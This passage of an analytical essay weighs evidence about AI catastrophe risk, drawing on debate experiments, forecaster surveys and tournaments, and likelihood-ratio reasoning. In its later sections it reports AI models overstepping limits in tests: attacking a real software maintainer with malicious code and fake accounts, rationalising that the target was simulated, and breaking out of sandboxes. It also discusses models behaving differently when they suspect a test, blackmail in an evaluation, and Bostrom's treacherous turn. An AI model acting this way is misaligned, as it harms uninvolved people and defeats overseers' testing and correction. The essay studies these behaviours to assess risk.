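More recent results are similar, but the benefit is smaller. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate. When a single expert argued for one answer, accuracy stayed about the same (51% before, 49% after). When the judges were language models weaker than the debaters, debate did not reliably help, and in some settings it made them less accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four ways to supervise a stronger system. Debate worked best for a given gap in skill between the supervisor and the system, but all four methods became less reliable as the system improved.

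Someone who has read only *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is like a judge who has heard from a single adviser. Reading Grace's list of gaps or Kraus's review as well is more like hearing a debate, which the experiments suggest should improve the reader's judgement. But the judges in the 2026 experiment were still wrong 42% of the time, and the AI debate is harder to judge for two reasons. Khan's debaters could settle a dispute by quoting the story, but no such text exists for checking predictions about the future. The experiments also gave both sides a capable advocate. If Sempere is right that far more people work full time on the case for catastrophe than on objections to it, a reader who looks for the objections may find them argued less well than they could be.

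### Arguments that a computer can check

Length alone doesn't make an argument unreliable. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra, has a human proof of about 15,000 pages. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that its staff and dozens of AI agents had turned the proof into a form that a computer can check line by line. They found errors in the published arguments, but most were minor.

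If Sempere's worry about long chains of reasoning applied to every kind of argument, this would be very surprising, because the classification has many thousands of steps. Mathematicians can rely on such a long argument because they define their terms exactly and can check each step without agreeing about the conclusion. When they find a gap, they can usually see what would fill it.

The classification is a favorable example, since specialists had used and examined this famous theorem for decades. A random sample of mathematical papers might do worse. But it shows how much an argument's reliability depends on whether people can check its steps. A computer could verify Carlsmith's multiplication, but not the probabilities he multiplies.

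### The record of disaster predictions

Another approach is to look at how similar predictions turned out, ignoring the steps of the argument. In the essay Nielsen discusses, Buterin uses overpopulation as his example. People have warned since 1798 that a growing population would run out of resources, and in the 1970s the "limits to growth" thesis extended the warning to industry. Buterin writes that these ideas have "a long history of being proven wrong", and they helped inspire China's one-child policy and mass forced sterilisation in India. Nielsen agrees that any real limits are far beyond what the pessimists thought.

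These warnings convinced many educated people, so they are good evidence that a false prediction of disaster can seem very persuasive. They don't show how often this happens, because other warnings were right. Nielsen mentions asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs as dangerous products that people gave up even though they were profitable. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, then common in spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, and scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed to cut production two years later. This prevented the worst consequences, so someone counting carelessly might list the warning as a false alarm.

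The result also depends on which predictions count as similar. Predictions of AI catastrophe could belong with predictions about new technologies, with predictions of the end of the world, or with warnings from the people who build the technology. Buterin distrusts the record of earlier pessimists but puts AI in a different class, because he thinks it is a new kind of mind that could overtake humans and that very few earlier developments resemble it.

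Counting how many warnings of human extinction came true can't show how accurate such warnings are, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one. Suppose that 100 planets each receive ten extinction warnings, and that each warning has a 10% chance of being right. About 35 of the planets would survive all ten. Historians on each of them would find that all ten warnings had been false, as they would if the warnings had never had any basis. Philosophers disagree about whether the historians could treat their own survival as evidence that the danger was small.

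This excuse doesn't apply to smaller disasters. If the predicted famines had killed hundreds of millions of people, many others would have survived to record it. Likewise, if someone predicts that AI will cause smaller disasters before extinction, everyone can see if those smaller disasters don't happen.

Scott Alexander has a different reply to people who cite past false alarms. If commentators had predicted every year that Fidel Castro was about to die, they would have been wrong for decades, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that Castro was immortal. Similarly, a doctor who keeps raising the dose of an experimental drug may worry each time and find the patient fine, but that doesn't mean any dose is safe. Alexander thinks people make this mistake about AI when they point out that earlier, smaller models turned out to be safe despite the warnings.

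To see how far this reply goes, suppose there is a 50% chance that AI never becomes dangerous, and a 50% chance that it does so at one of the next ten generations of models, each equally likely. The chance that the first generation is the dangerous one is then 5%. If the first three generations turn out to be safe, the chance that AI will *ever* become dangerous falls from 50% to 41%, but the chance that the next generation is dangerous rises slightly, from 5% to 5.9%.

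Safe generations are therefore fairly weak evidence against a warning that the danger will come eventually, but much stronger evidence against a forecast that a particular generation will be the dangerous one. Alexander's reply is a defense of the general warning, not the specific forecast, and it gives no positive reason to believe either. Someone who can always say "not yet" should be able to say how many safe generations would change their mind.

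The reader who starts at 2% can accidentally count failed predictions twice, just as they can with the strangeness of the conclusion. If they chose 2% partly because earlier predictions of disaster were wrong, those failures have already lowered their estimate. They can still use the overpopulation example as evidence that false arguments for disaster convince people.

### A likelihood ratio for the case for AI catastrophe

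The only direct measurements come from the quiz experiments, and the likelihood ratios in the table run from 1.1 to 2.4. A reader who starts at 2% would end up between 2.3% and 4.7% after reading a one-sided case for AI catastrophe. These figures may be too high, because the case for AI catastrophe is a forecast by people who mostly believe it, and the ratio seems to have been only about 1.5 for short-term forecasts and 1.3 for human advisers who believed what they said. The people making the case have also had years to improve it, whereas the advisers had five minutes.

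A careful reader can also spend weeks on the argument, consult critics and look up facts, none of which the quiz takers could do. The debate experiments suggest that hearing an opponent helps, although nobody has tested how much with this kind of question. Someone who reads both sides thoroughly and is still convinced could reasonably use a ratio above 2.4.

Moving from 2% to 50% requires true arguments to convince the reader 49 times as often as false ones, and the actual ratio seems unlikely to be anywhere near that. In one experiment, human advisers who argued for false answers they had rejected themselves still succeeded 26% of the time. If false arguments convince a reader that often, the ratio can't be higher than about 4 even if true arguments convince them every time, and a 2% estimate should rise to at most about 7%. To justify 50%, the reader would have to be more than ten times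 better at resisting false arguments than the people in that experiment, on a subject where they have never been able to check their answers.

This limit applies only to the evidence a reader gets from being convinced by the argument. A reader who independently confirms one of its premises, for example by observing how AI systems behave, has further evidence, which could be much stronger. Mathematicians are justified in trusting a 15,000-page proof because they have checked its steps and don't have to rely on how convincing it seems.

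The starting estimate still matters a lot, because a reader who started at 10% would end up between 11% and 21% with the same ratios.

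## What surveys and forecasting records show about reliability on AI risk

A reader who isn't sure whether 2% or 10% was a sensible starting estimate can look at what better-informed people believe. Researchers have collected estimates from people who build AI systems and from forecasters with excellent records on other subjects. They have also checked some of these people's predictions about AI, but only those about its capabilities.

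### Surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Others, chosen at random, answered the same question about the next 100 years only, and their median was 5% and their mean 14.4%. The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very large figures.

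In a third version, Grace and colleagues asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median rose to 10%. Extinction or disempowerment from that one cause can't be more likely than from AI advances of any kind. The added detail seems to have swayed the researchers surveyed, much as the mention of an invasion of Poland swayed the forecasters in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

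Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of these questions and to the survey's links with effective altruism, a movement that regards AI as one of the main threats to humanity. People worried about AI might also have been more willing to take part. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitations didn't mention risk and that only about one respondent in ten had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median estimate was still 5%.

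So a worried minority probably didn't produce the 5%. But it is a poor figure to defer to, because people who had hardly considered the question gave the same answer as the whole group.

The 5% may also partly reflect how people use percentages. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cited the institute's research on the public. In that research, estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude when the institute asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages. A drop that large would turn 5% into one in 20 million. An employee of the institute replied that experts and practised forecasters were probably less susceptible to this effect.

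People can also assign a low probability to disaster while having other priorities. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most of the concerns in thousands of open-ended answers were about more immediate social harms. Someone who gave such an answer could still put the probability of extinction at 5%.

The newest estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 300 computer scientists, economists, and industry and policy specialists. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median estimate of 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. "Slow" means that AI remains a capable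 assistant to human workers, and "rapid" means that it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. Audience members at a public event at Harvard answered a question that used wording from *Thousands of AI Authors*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer before the event began was between 40% and 60%. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are evidently not typical of AI researchers.

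### Familiarity and concern

Perhaps readers should give more weight to experts who have studied the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics, about their beliefs and their knowledge of AI safety. 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea, which underlies Carlsmith's argument, that almost any long-term aim gives a system a reason to seek power.

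The experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

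The same correlation would appear if concern came first, because people who find the danger plausible have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Trammell's model of how believers come to dominate a subject predicts this even if the arguments are bad. Safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risk, made up about a tenth of Field's sample and may account for part of the pattern. The correlation is also weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence explains only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks were overstated.

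Field directly tested the effect of learning by giving each participant one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts changed opinions much. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics are unconvinced only because they haven't heard the arguments, since people can't learn a whole subject in five minutes.

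Field also found that the most worried participants knew slightly less about the engineering side of machine learning. A sceptic who concluded from this that concern comes from not understanding how AI systems work would be making the same mistake in reverse.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes to fill in. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI, debate the risks from June to October 2022, and offered them money to do it well. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting competitions, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within two years.

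Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed and revised them in teams. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the most accurate forecaster, so the institute used reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. The institute also gave prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast better.

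Hadshar, who wrote a summary of the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for events caused by AI:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The outcome in the last two rows is narrower than what Carlsmith and others mean by an AI catastrophe. It excludes a scenario in which AI systems take permanent control but leave billions of people alive. A superforecaster could therefore answer 0.38% here and, without contradiction, give a much higher probability for the loss of human control.

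In their discussions, sceptics stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, since some people live in very remote places and AI would gain little by hunting them down. Worried participants replied that AI might improve itself until it found a way, and that it would only need to succeed once. Very few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

The best reciprocal scorers in both groups gave lower estimates of the risk. This would be a reason to trust the low estimates if good reciprocal scorers were also good long-range forecasters, but nobody knows whether they are. Superforecasters scored better overall only because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasting together.

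The experts weren't a neutral sample either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The format may also have made persuasion difficult. One participant recalled waiting over a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates and forgetting the details by the time they came.

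### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and the concerned

Scott Alexander suggested that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, wasn't enough for people new to the arguments about AI. The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group that discussed only AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI read background material, argued online and met on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

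At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The concerned group's median odds went from about 330 times the sceptics' to about 210 times. Arguments explain only part of this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

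Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The sceptics tended to doubt that theoretical arguments with many steps are useful for forecasting. In effect, they gave convincing arguments less weight and stayed close to their starting assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group gave these arguments more weight and started from a different comparison, the arrival of humans, which drove many large mammals to extinction.

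The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, to a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in human well-being. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Some sceptics thought that even a 1% risk was far too high.

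One of the best predictors of whether participants would change their minds by 2030 was whether people they respected changed theirs. That may be sensible, but it means the estimates within each group weren't independent.

### Who foresaw AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four were about how well AI would do on mathematics and language tests. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

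| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each of the four results a probability 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they all depend on how fast AI improves, so they are closer to a single observation and justify trusting the experts only somewhat more on this subject.

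The experts had no such advantage on other topics. They expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 per kilogram by 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts seem to expect faster change in their own fields than superforecasters do, which was right for AI but wrong for green technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

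Forecasts have continued to underestimate AI progress since then, although not always. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median LEAP expert expected the best score on a difficult programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the questions. But the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents to a survey about AI progress in 2025 were about right on test scores, though they underestimated revenue growth.

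The most dramatic advance since then has been in mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and that superforecasters and the public largely agreed. Some doubters said AI could apply known techniques but lacked the creativity for such problems.

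AI has since helped to solve one of the seven. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

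The proof doesn't settle LEAP's question yet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute does, and that the institute waits at least two years after publication. Because of that wait, he gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but he gave 40% for 2030. Others who gave a low figure for 2030 may also have expected a proof within a few years, followed by a long wait for Clay's recognition. The wait can't explain low figures for 2040, and the most doubtful tenth of the experts gave AI no more than a 10% chance by then. The experts and superforecasters had almost identical medians for 2030, 20.4% and 20.5%, so the proof doesn't show that either group was more accurate.

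Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, experts and superforecasters had already raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society, superforecasters by about twice as much. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. The Riemann proof also fits poorly with LEAP's slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant. That is a reason to give more weight to the experts' 10% estimate of a catastrophe than to their 2% estimate. But the rapid scenario also requires AI to match the best humans at physical tasks, which a proof can't show.

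### Forecasting capabilities and forecasting catastrophe

Nobody has a record of accuracy on AI catastrophe, since none of the long-range forecasts has resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk. So even if better short-range forecasters are also more reliable about the long run, the tournament results don't favor higher or lower estimates of that risk.

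Other forecasting records don't settle it either. One commenter on the tournament noticed that Samotsvety, a group that includes Sempere, had done very well in open competitions and gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter, who also gives higher estimates, admitted that this was a tiny and possibly biased sample.

Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which group's forecasts were better. The superforecasters gave extinction by then a 0.38% chance and the AI experts gave it 3%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03. Someone who began evenly split between the two groups would end up 50.7% confident in the superforecasters. Even if the two forecasts were 2% and 50%, survival would favour the lower one by a factor of only about two.

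The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress weaken one of their reasons for low estimates, the assumption that the world changes slowly. How much this matters depends on their other reasons. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Even under this shared assumption, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters'.

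The same pattern was starker in the eight-week project. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. The two groups disagreed on questions about which test scores and mathematical proofs provide little evidence: whether such systems would commonly develop goals that lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond.

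### What divides public figures

Well-known figures disagree even more widely than survey respondents. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, says 10% to 20%, but adds that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

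*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, then compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs, and the language models traced each of these disagreements to the premises behind it.

On average, 40% of the roots of disagreement were claims about what causes what, 26% were forecasts, 19% were claims about current facts, and 11% were values. Claims about current facts made up 39% of the premises, so opponents disagreed about them about half as often as they would have if every kind of premise were equally contentious.

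LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on what AI can do now. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, and thinks people will have AI assistants at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them. He also points out that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and eventually modify themselves, and thinks humanity gets no second chance after an existential mistake. The record of AI progress is evidence about whether safety measures can keep up, but not about whether people could recover if those measures failed.

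Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and people don't always state their real reasons. Koçak and colleagues also relied on language models to classify the disagreements, though human reviewers checked a sample of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented. Their main result fits what Rosenberg and colleagues found when opponents spent eight weeks questioning each other. Pessimistic arguments averaged 5.9 premises across all the podcast's topics, only slightly more than the 5.5 for optimistic ones, so Sempere's worry about long chains of reasoning applies to both sides.

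Disagreements about causes are at least open to evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, because they trust demonstrations more than theory, and the concerned group would become less worried if it didn't. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%.

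## Whether observed AI behaviour reduces the need for argument

A reader who distrusts convincing arguments, like the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project, can ask for observations of AI behaviour. Observations can be much stronger evidence than arguments, but someone still has to work out what they imply about systems that don't exist yet.

### The demand for testable predictions

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory about how training shapes AI should predict something about the systems people already have. They don't expect anyone to produce a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about superintelligence. Their company would be worse off if people accepted the case for catastrophe.

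They think *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* fails this test. Its main chapter on misalignment has about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 words of stories about an invented AI company, but almost no experimental results. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares do list some real misbehaviour, which they take as signs of "alien drives": a Claude model resorted to blackmail in a test, ChatGPT became absurdly flattering after an update, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, flattery and antisemitism are all distinctly human. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that developers made chatbots much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, watching for problems and fixing what they found.

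They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection could change only genes, which don't contain what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the process used to train an AI model, directly adjusts all of the model's numbers, which is more like how a brain learns. If AI training resembles a brain's learning, developers should mostly get what they train for, just as someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

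Collier, who does worry about superintelligence, makes a related complaint in *More Was Possible*, pointing out that Yudkowsky already expected AI to have alien values in 2006, when he assumed programmers would write it by hand. The book now argues for the same conclusion on the grounds that developers grow AI systems rather than write them. If he would have reached the conclusion either way, the fact that developers grow them can't be what supports it.

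### The first critical attempt

Some of the replies dispute what the observations show. S.K., who answered the essay line by line on the forum LessWrong, thinks a few of the failures really are alien, such as a version of ChatGPT that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post about it online. S.K. adds that human-like drives wouldn't be very reassuring either, since humans have committed genocide. S.K. also argues that nobody catches chatbots plotting to kill everyone because no existing AI could take over or survive without people, so a plot would gain it nothing. We would therefore expect to see few plots whether or not later systems will be dangerous.

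Barnett and colleagues compare such suspicions to wondering whether a coworker's homemade cookies are poisoned, which they say is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. But people know from experience that coworkers rarely poison anyone, and nobody has a comparable record for systems more capable than humans. Developers have also trained chatbots to seem friendly. Like a job applicant's good manners at an interview, that friendliness is some evidence of character, but weaker than it would be if there were no reason to make a good impression.

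The most important reply is that past successes don't test the dangerous case. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into the periods before and after AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone. Engineers can learn from mistakes only in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second, when the first serious failure would kill everyone. Any improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 happened in the first period.

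Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line is so sharp. Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to spend a long time in that middle range, where people can notice problems and correct them. Collier thinks the claim that humanity gets only one attempt depends on AI suddenly becoming far more capable than people, an assumption the book barely defends. She reports that Yudkowsky thinks his arguments don't need a sudden leap.

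Yudkowsky is right that gradual progress doesn't fully remove the problem. However slowly AI improves, there will be a first time when AI systems could defeat humanity if they tried, and nobody will have tested them in that position. But gradual progress helps with failures that appear earlier in a milder form. A model that ignores other people's interests to finish a task may do so while it is still weak enough for people to stop it, whereas one that behaves well only because it can't yet win would give no such warning. So each side needs an argument about which kind of failure to expect, because the hope that fixes will keep working as AI improves is also a prediction.

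### An attack on a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, saw a serious failure of the first kind in July 2026. It gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. To measure their full abilities, staff left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no real-world harm.

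The set-up partly explains this behaviour. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve legitimately, and nobody had told the models not to deceive outsiders. But Mythos 5 also behaved this way in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge legitimately.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although when asked separately, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

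Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming that the maintainer was part of the simulation, but its reasons were poor. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, as many human programmers' projects do. Another was that the date was 2026, although Mythos 5 came out in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 such faulty justifications, all of which supported carrying on. They think this was a form of motivated reasoning, probably because the model's training had favoured finishing tasks.

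Barnett and colleagues could cite the incident as evidence for their view, because motivated reasoning is a very human fault. Yudkowsky and Soares could also cite it for theirs, because a drive to finish tasks usually coincides with helpfulness, and here it didn't. Neither side had said in advance how likely such an incident was, so it does little to show which view is right.

An incident like this would be almost certain by now if catastrophe were likely, but it would still be fairly probable if catastrophe were unlikely, since AI is a young technology and testers are looking for failures under deliberately permissive conditions. If those probabilities are 90% and 60%, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and a reader who gave catastrophe a 2% chance should move to about 3%. The incident is much stronger evidence against the view that present training already makes models respect other people's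 interests. If it had only a 5% chance under that view and a 90% chance otherwise, the ratio against the view would be 18. The incident also supports Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, more than it supports his conclusion, which depends on later premises that remain in doubt.

How often such things happen also matters. After four earlier incidents in which models in cybersecurity tests reached the real internet because of a configuration error, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and it found no other cases as serious. That is reassuring, but Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed one of the incidents, because the model's bad reasoning made its actions sound acceptable.

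Ordinary precautions might have prevented much of the trouble in the recent incidents. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests. This supports the idea that people can correct such problems, at least while a human reviewer can still stop the model.

### Fewer violations and more suspicion

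Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the attack was a one-off by running eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recording how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also looked at the reasons the models gave for stopping short of this.

| Model | Developer | Attempted attacks | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
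| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate of attempted attacks doesn't always reflect restraint. GPT-5.5 never attempted one, but mostly because it expected to fail. The rate then rose from 0% to 7% to 32% over three successive OpenAI models, which doesn't suggest steady correction. However, in 89% of runs GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tools were returning made-up results, so it might have acted differently on a real network.

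Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, and a separate test gave a similar result. Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from other systems, and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 39% of scenarios for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

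This is what Barnett and colleagues would predict, since the developer found a problem and the next models had less of it. But a large fall in misbehaviour would also be fairly likely if catastrophe were coming, because developers would train away whatever misbehaviour they could measure. If the probability of such a fall is 80% when catastrophe is unlikely and 60% when it is likely, a reader who gives catastrophe a 2% chance should lower that to about 1.5%.

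That calculation assumes the models behave the same way outside tests, which is getting harder to establish. The possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of the simulated hacking challenges. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that it came up in 96% of cases when a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 was given a different test. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Anthropic's newer models showed much more suspicion of being tested, and say they can't confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment.

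Suppose a model broke out of the weakened sandbox in 39% of the scenarios where it didn't suspect a test, and never where it did. If it suspected a test in 92% of scenarios, its overall rate would be 3.1%, so suspicion alone could explain the whole improvement. Nobody has shown that it does, and the 96% comes from a different test. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. But the possibility that suspicion explains the improvement should bring the likelihood ratio closer to 1. If the ratio is 0.9 instead of 0.75, the fall in the breakout rate lowers the reader's estimate from 2% to 1.8%, and the July incident then raises it to about 2.7%.

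Models' growing suspicion that they are being tested is hardly evidence about catastrophe by itself, because more capable models would get better at recognising artificial tests whether or not they had dangerous aims. It mainly weakens the evidence from good test results.

Even a real improvement in behaviour may not reduce risk. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called an earlier model, Mythos Preview, its best-aligned so far and probably its greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared it to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a beginner but takes climbers to more dangerous places.

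### Danaher on good behaviour as evidence

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* warned that a sufficiently clever AI with unfriendly aims would behave well in tests while it was weak, so that people would release it, and would turn on them once they couldn't stop it. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* argued in 2015 that this reasoning resembles sceptical theism, a well-known position in the philosophy of religion.

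Bostrom argues that we can't infer that an AI is friendly from the fact that it seems friendly. Sceptical theists object in much the same way to an argument about suffering. Critics of religion point to suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as that of a deer burning to death unseen in a forest fire. They infer that it probably does serve no purpose, and that a perfectly good, all-powerful God wouldn't have allowed it. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little to draw this inference, because God could have reasons beyond our understanding.

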